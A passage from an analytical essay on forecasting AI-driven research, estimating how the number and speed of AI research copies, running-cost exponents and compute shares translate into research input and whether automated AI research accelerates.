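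Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and some steps have to wait for others. *GATE* anchors on an exponent of about 0.4, so ten times as many workers provide about 2.5 times (10^0.4) the research input.

This reduces the effect of the cost exponent. After a 10,000-fold rise in training compute, research input from AI workers is 13 times higher with a cost exponent of 0.3, 6.3 times higher with 0.5 and 3 times higher with 0.7. Between exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, research input differs about fourfold, while the number of workers differs 40-fold.

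Even so, the low, middle and high counts for the 1e27 run differ enough to matter. Suppose 50,000 people do software research for leading AI systems, in line with Davidson's estimate, each AI worker is as good as one of them, and the whole cluster does research. The low count of 1,700 then raises research input by 1 percent, the middle count of 87,000 by 50 percent, and the high count of 3.9 million nearly sixfold.

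Worker counts arguably matter little once they are large. In Dean's forecast, the number of copies doubles during 2027 and their speed nearly doubles, so total output rises 3.7-fold. With an exponent of 0.4, that would raise research input 1.7-fold. Over the same period, the forecast's multiplier on AI research progress rises from 4 to 2,000. Almost all of that increase must come from the AIs becoming better researchers, so the number of copies contributes little to the scenario's takeoff.

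Dean also thinks that compute for experiments will be scarcer than labour. The forecast keeps the share of compute used to run AI researchers at 6 percent through 2027, while the share used for experiments rises from 14 to 35 percent. If each copy needed four times as much compute, the company could still run the same number of copies by raising the share for running them to 24 percent, though this would take compute from other uses. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's response to the worry that a lack of compute will slow progress, which is that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute. That response also depends more on the researchers' quality than on their number.

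Headcounts are an even less reliable measure of research input because the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. On Dean's thousand chips, 440,000 slow copies generate about 15 times as many tokens in total as 1,000 fast ones. But if the 0.4 exponent applies only to the number of copies and speed counts in full, the fast copies provide 2.6 times as much research input as the slow ones. They would lose that advantage if they spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

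Outside research, there may not be enough demand for all the agents that the projected compute could run. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of that compute earned money at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

The main reply is that worker counts determine when automation becomes affordable. *Counting AGIs* argues that if AGI is expensive to run, the world would barely change just after it arrives, while a hundred million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would be similar to doubling the US workforce. Many forecasts therefore depend on how long a shortage of AI workers would last.

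An error in the cost exponent would change the projected number of workers only if the work needs the newest model. In that case, with agentic capacity growing 4.6-fold a year and model size following the square-root rule, the number of workers grows 2.1-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage takes about three years to close. If an older level of capability is enough, the model doesn't need to get larger, and better algorithms make it cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 3.2-fold yearly fall in this cost. Combined with the same growth in capacity, that makes the number of workers grow almost 15-fold a year, and the shortage closes in about ten months.

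The number of AI workers also affects how much AI research speeds up further AI research, and a modest difference can compound. Suppose that AI workers do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that a round of progress makes training ten times as efficient. If running costs also fall by a factor of 10, there are 10 times as many workers and 2.5 times as much research input. If running costs fall only by the square root of 10, there are 3.2 times as many workers and 1.6 times as much research input.

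Suppose the next tenfold gain takes twice as much research as the last one. In the first case it arrives in 80 percent of the time the last one took, so progress speeds up, while in the second it takes 26 percent longer, so progress slows down. The doubling is illustrative, and the example ignores improvements in the workers' ability, which would favour acceleration in both cases. But when the returns to research are near the threshold, the link between training efficiency and running cost can determine whether progress accelerates, even though a tenfold error in the number of workers changes the research input at any one time by only 2.5-fold.
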